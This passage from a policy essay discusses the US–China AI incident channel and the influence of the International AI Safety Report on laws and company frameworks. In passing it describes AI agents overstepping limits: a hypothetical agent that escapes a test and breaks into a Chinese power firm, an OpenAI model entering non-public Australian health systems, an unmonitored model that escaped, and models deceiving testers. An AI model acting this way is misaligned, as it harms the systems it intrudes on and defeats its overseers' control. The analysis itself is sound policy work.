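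*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first round of the dialogue had also taken place by then, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. This is one of the clearer cases in which American policy was more cautious than the president's rhetoric.

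The channel is meant to keep one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack by the other. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese electricity firm. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning could stop the Chinese government from retaliating, if it believed the warning. But a government that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same message, so the warning would need technical details that the other side could check. Those details might expose a company's secrets.

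Two months later, there was still no public procedure for any of this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no statement of who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria either side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

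Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but mentions no progress on the channel. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. Its author, Gilad Abiri, wanted the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

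The channel also leaves out every other country. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Australia is not part of the US–China arrangement and is not on either list of Paris Call signatories.

### Traces of the report in rules and policies

The report has had little visible effect on the rules themselves. The Paris Call lists the Seoul pledges, the Évian meeting and a Security Council session among the work it builds on, but does not mention the report. The duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws depend on the number of operations used in training, revenue and numbers of casualties, not on the conclusions of Bengio's panel. The tests and thresholds in companies' frameworks don't depend on those conclusions either, and several of the frameworks predate the report's first full edition.

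The report's influence is easier to see in how people argue. The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. The Carnegie Endowment's study of California's law describes the same dilemma, and its lead author, Scott Singer, belongs to the report's writing group. Bengio also helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both links run through people who worked on the report, so it is hard to say whether the influence came from the report or from them.

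Companies and legislatures seem to influence the International AI Safety Report more than it influences them. Companies test models, write frameworks and disclose incidents, legislatures pass laws, and the next edition records these developments.

### Is shared evidence enough?

The best defence of the report is that agreement on facts has to come before agreement on rules. China and Britain would struggle to negotiate a common limit on dangerous models, but experts nominated by each country have commented on the same account of what those models can do. If an incident forces a quick negotiation, the participants will not have to begin by arguing about whether models can deceive a tester. The lack of commitments also helped the report survive. The work did not depend on a treaty or a vote, and it continued after the United States left.

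The opposing view is that the report became a substitute for action, because ministers can welcome a new edition each year, point to the remaining disagreements among experts and wait for the next one. The Paris Call gives this view some support, since the summit commitments it cites date from Seoul, two and a half years earlier.

The chronology counts against the stronger form of that claim. The interim report and the Seoul pledges appeared in the same month, so the report did not crowd out commitments when governments and companies wanted to make them. Commitments became scarcer after Washington changed its policy, and there is no sign that Washington would have decided differently without the report.

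Still, the February 2026 warning about unreliable tests shows the limits of publishing evidence that nobody has to respond to. The warning was public months before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had reviewed the edition that contained it, but OpenAI was still not monitoring the model that escaped. Governments could easily fix part of this by promising to reply publicly to each edition within, say, 90 days, stating which findings they accept and what they will do about them. Bengio's writers could still avoid recommending policy, but the governments that nominate the panel would have to state their own.
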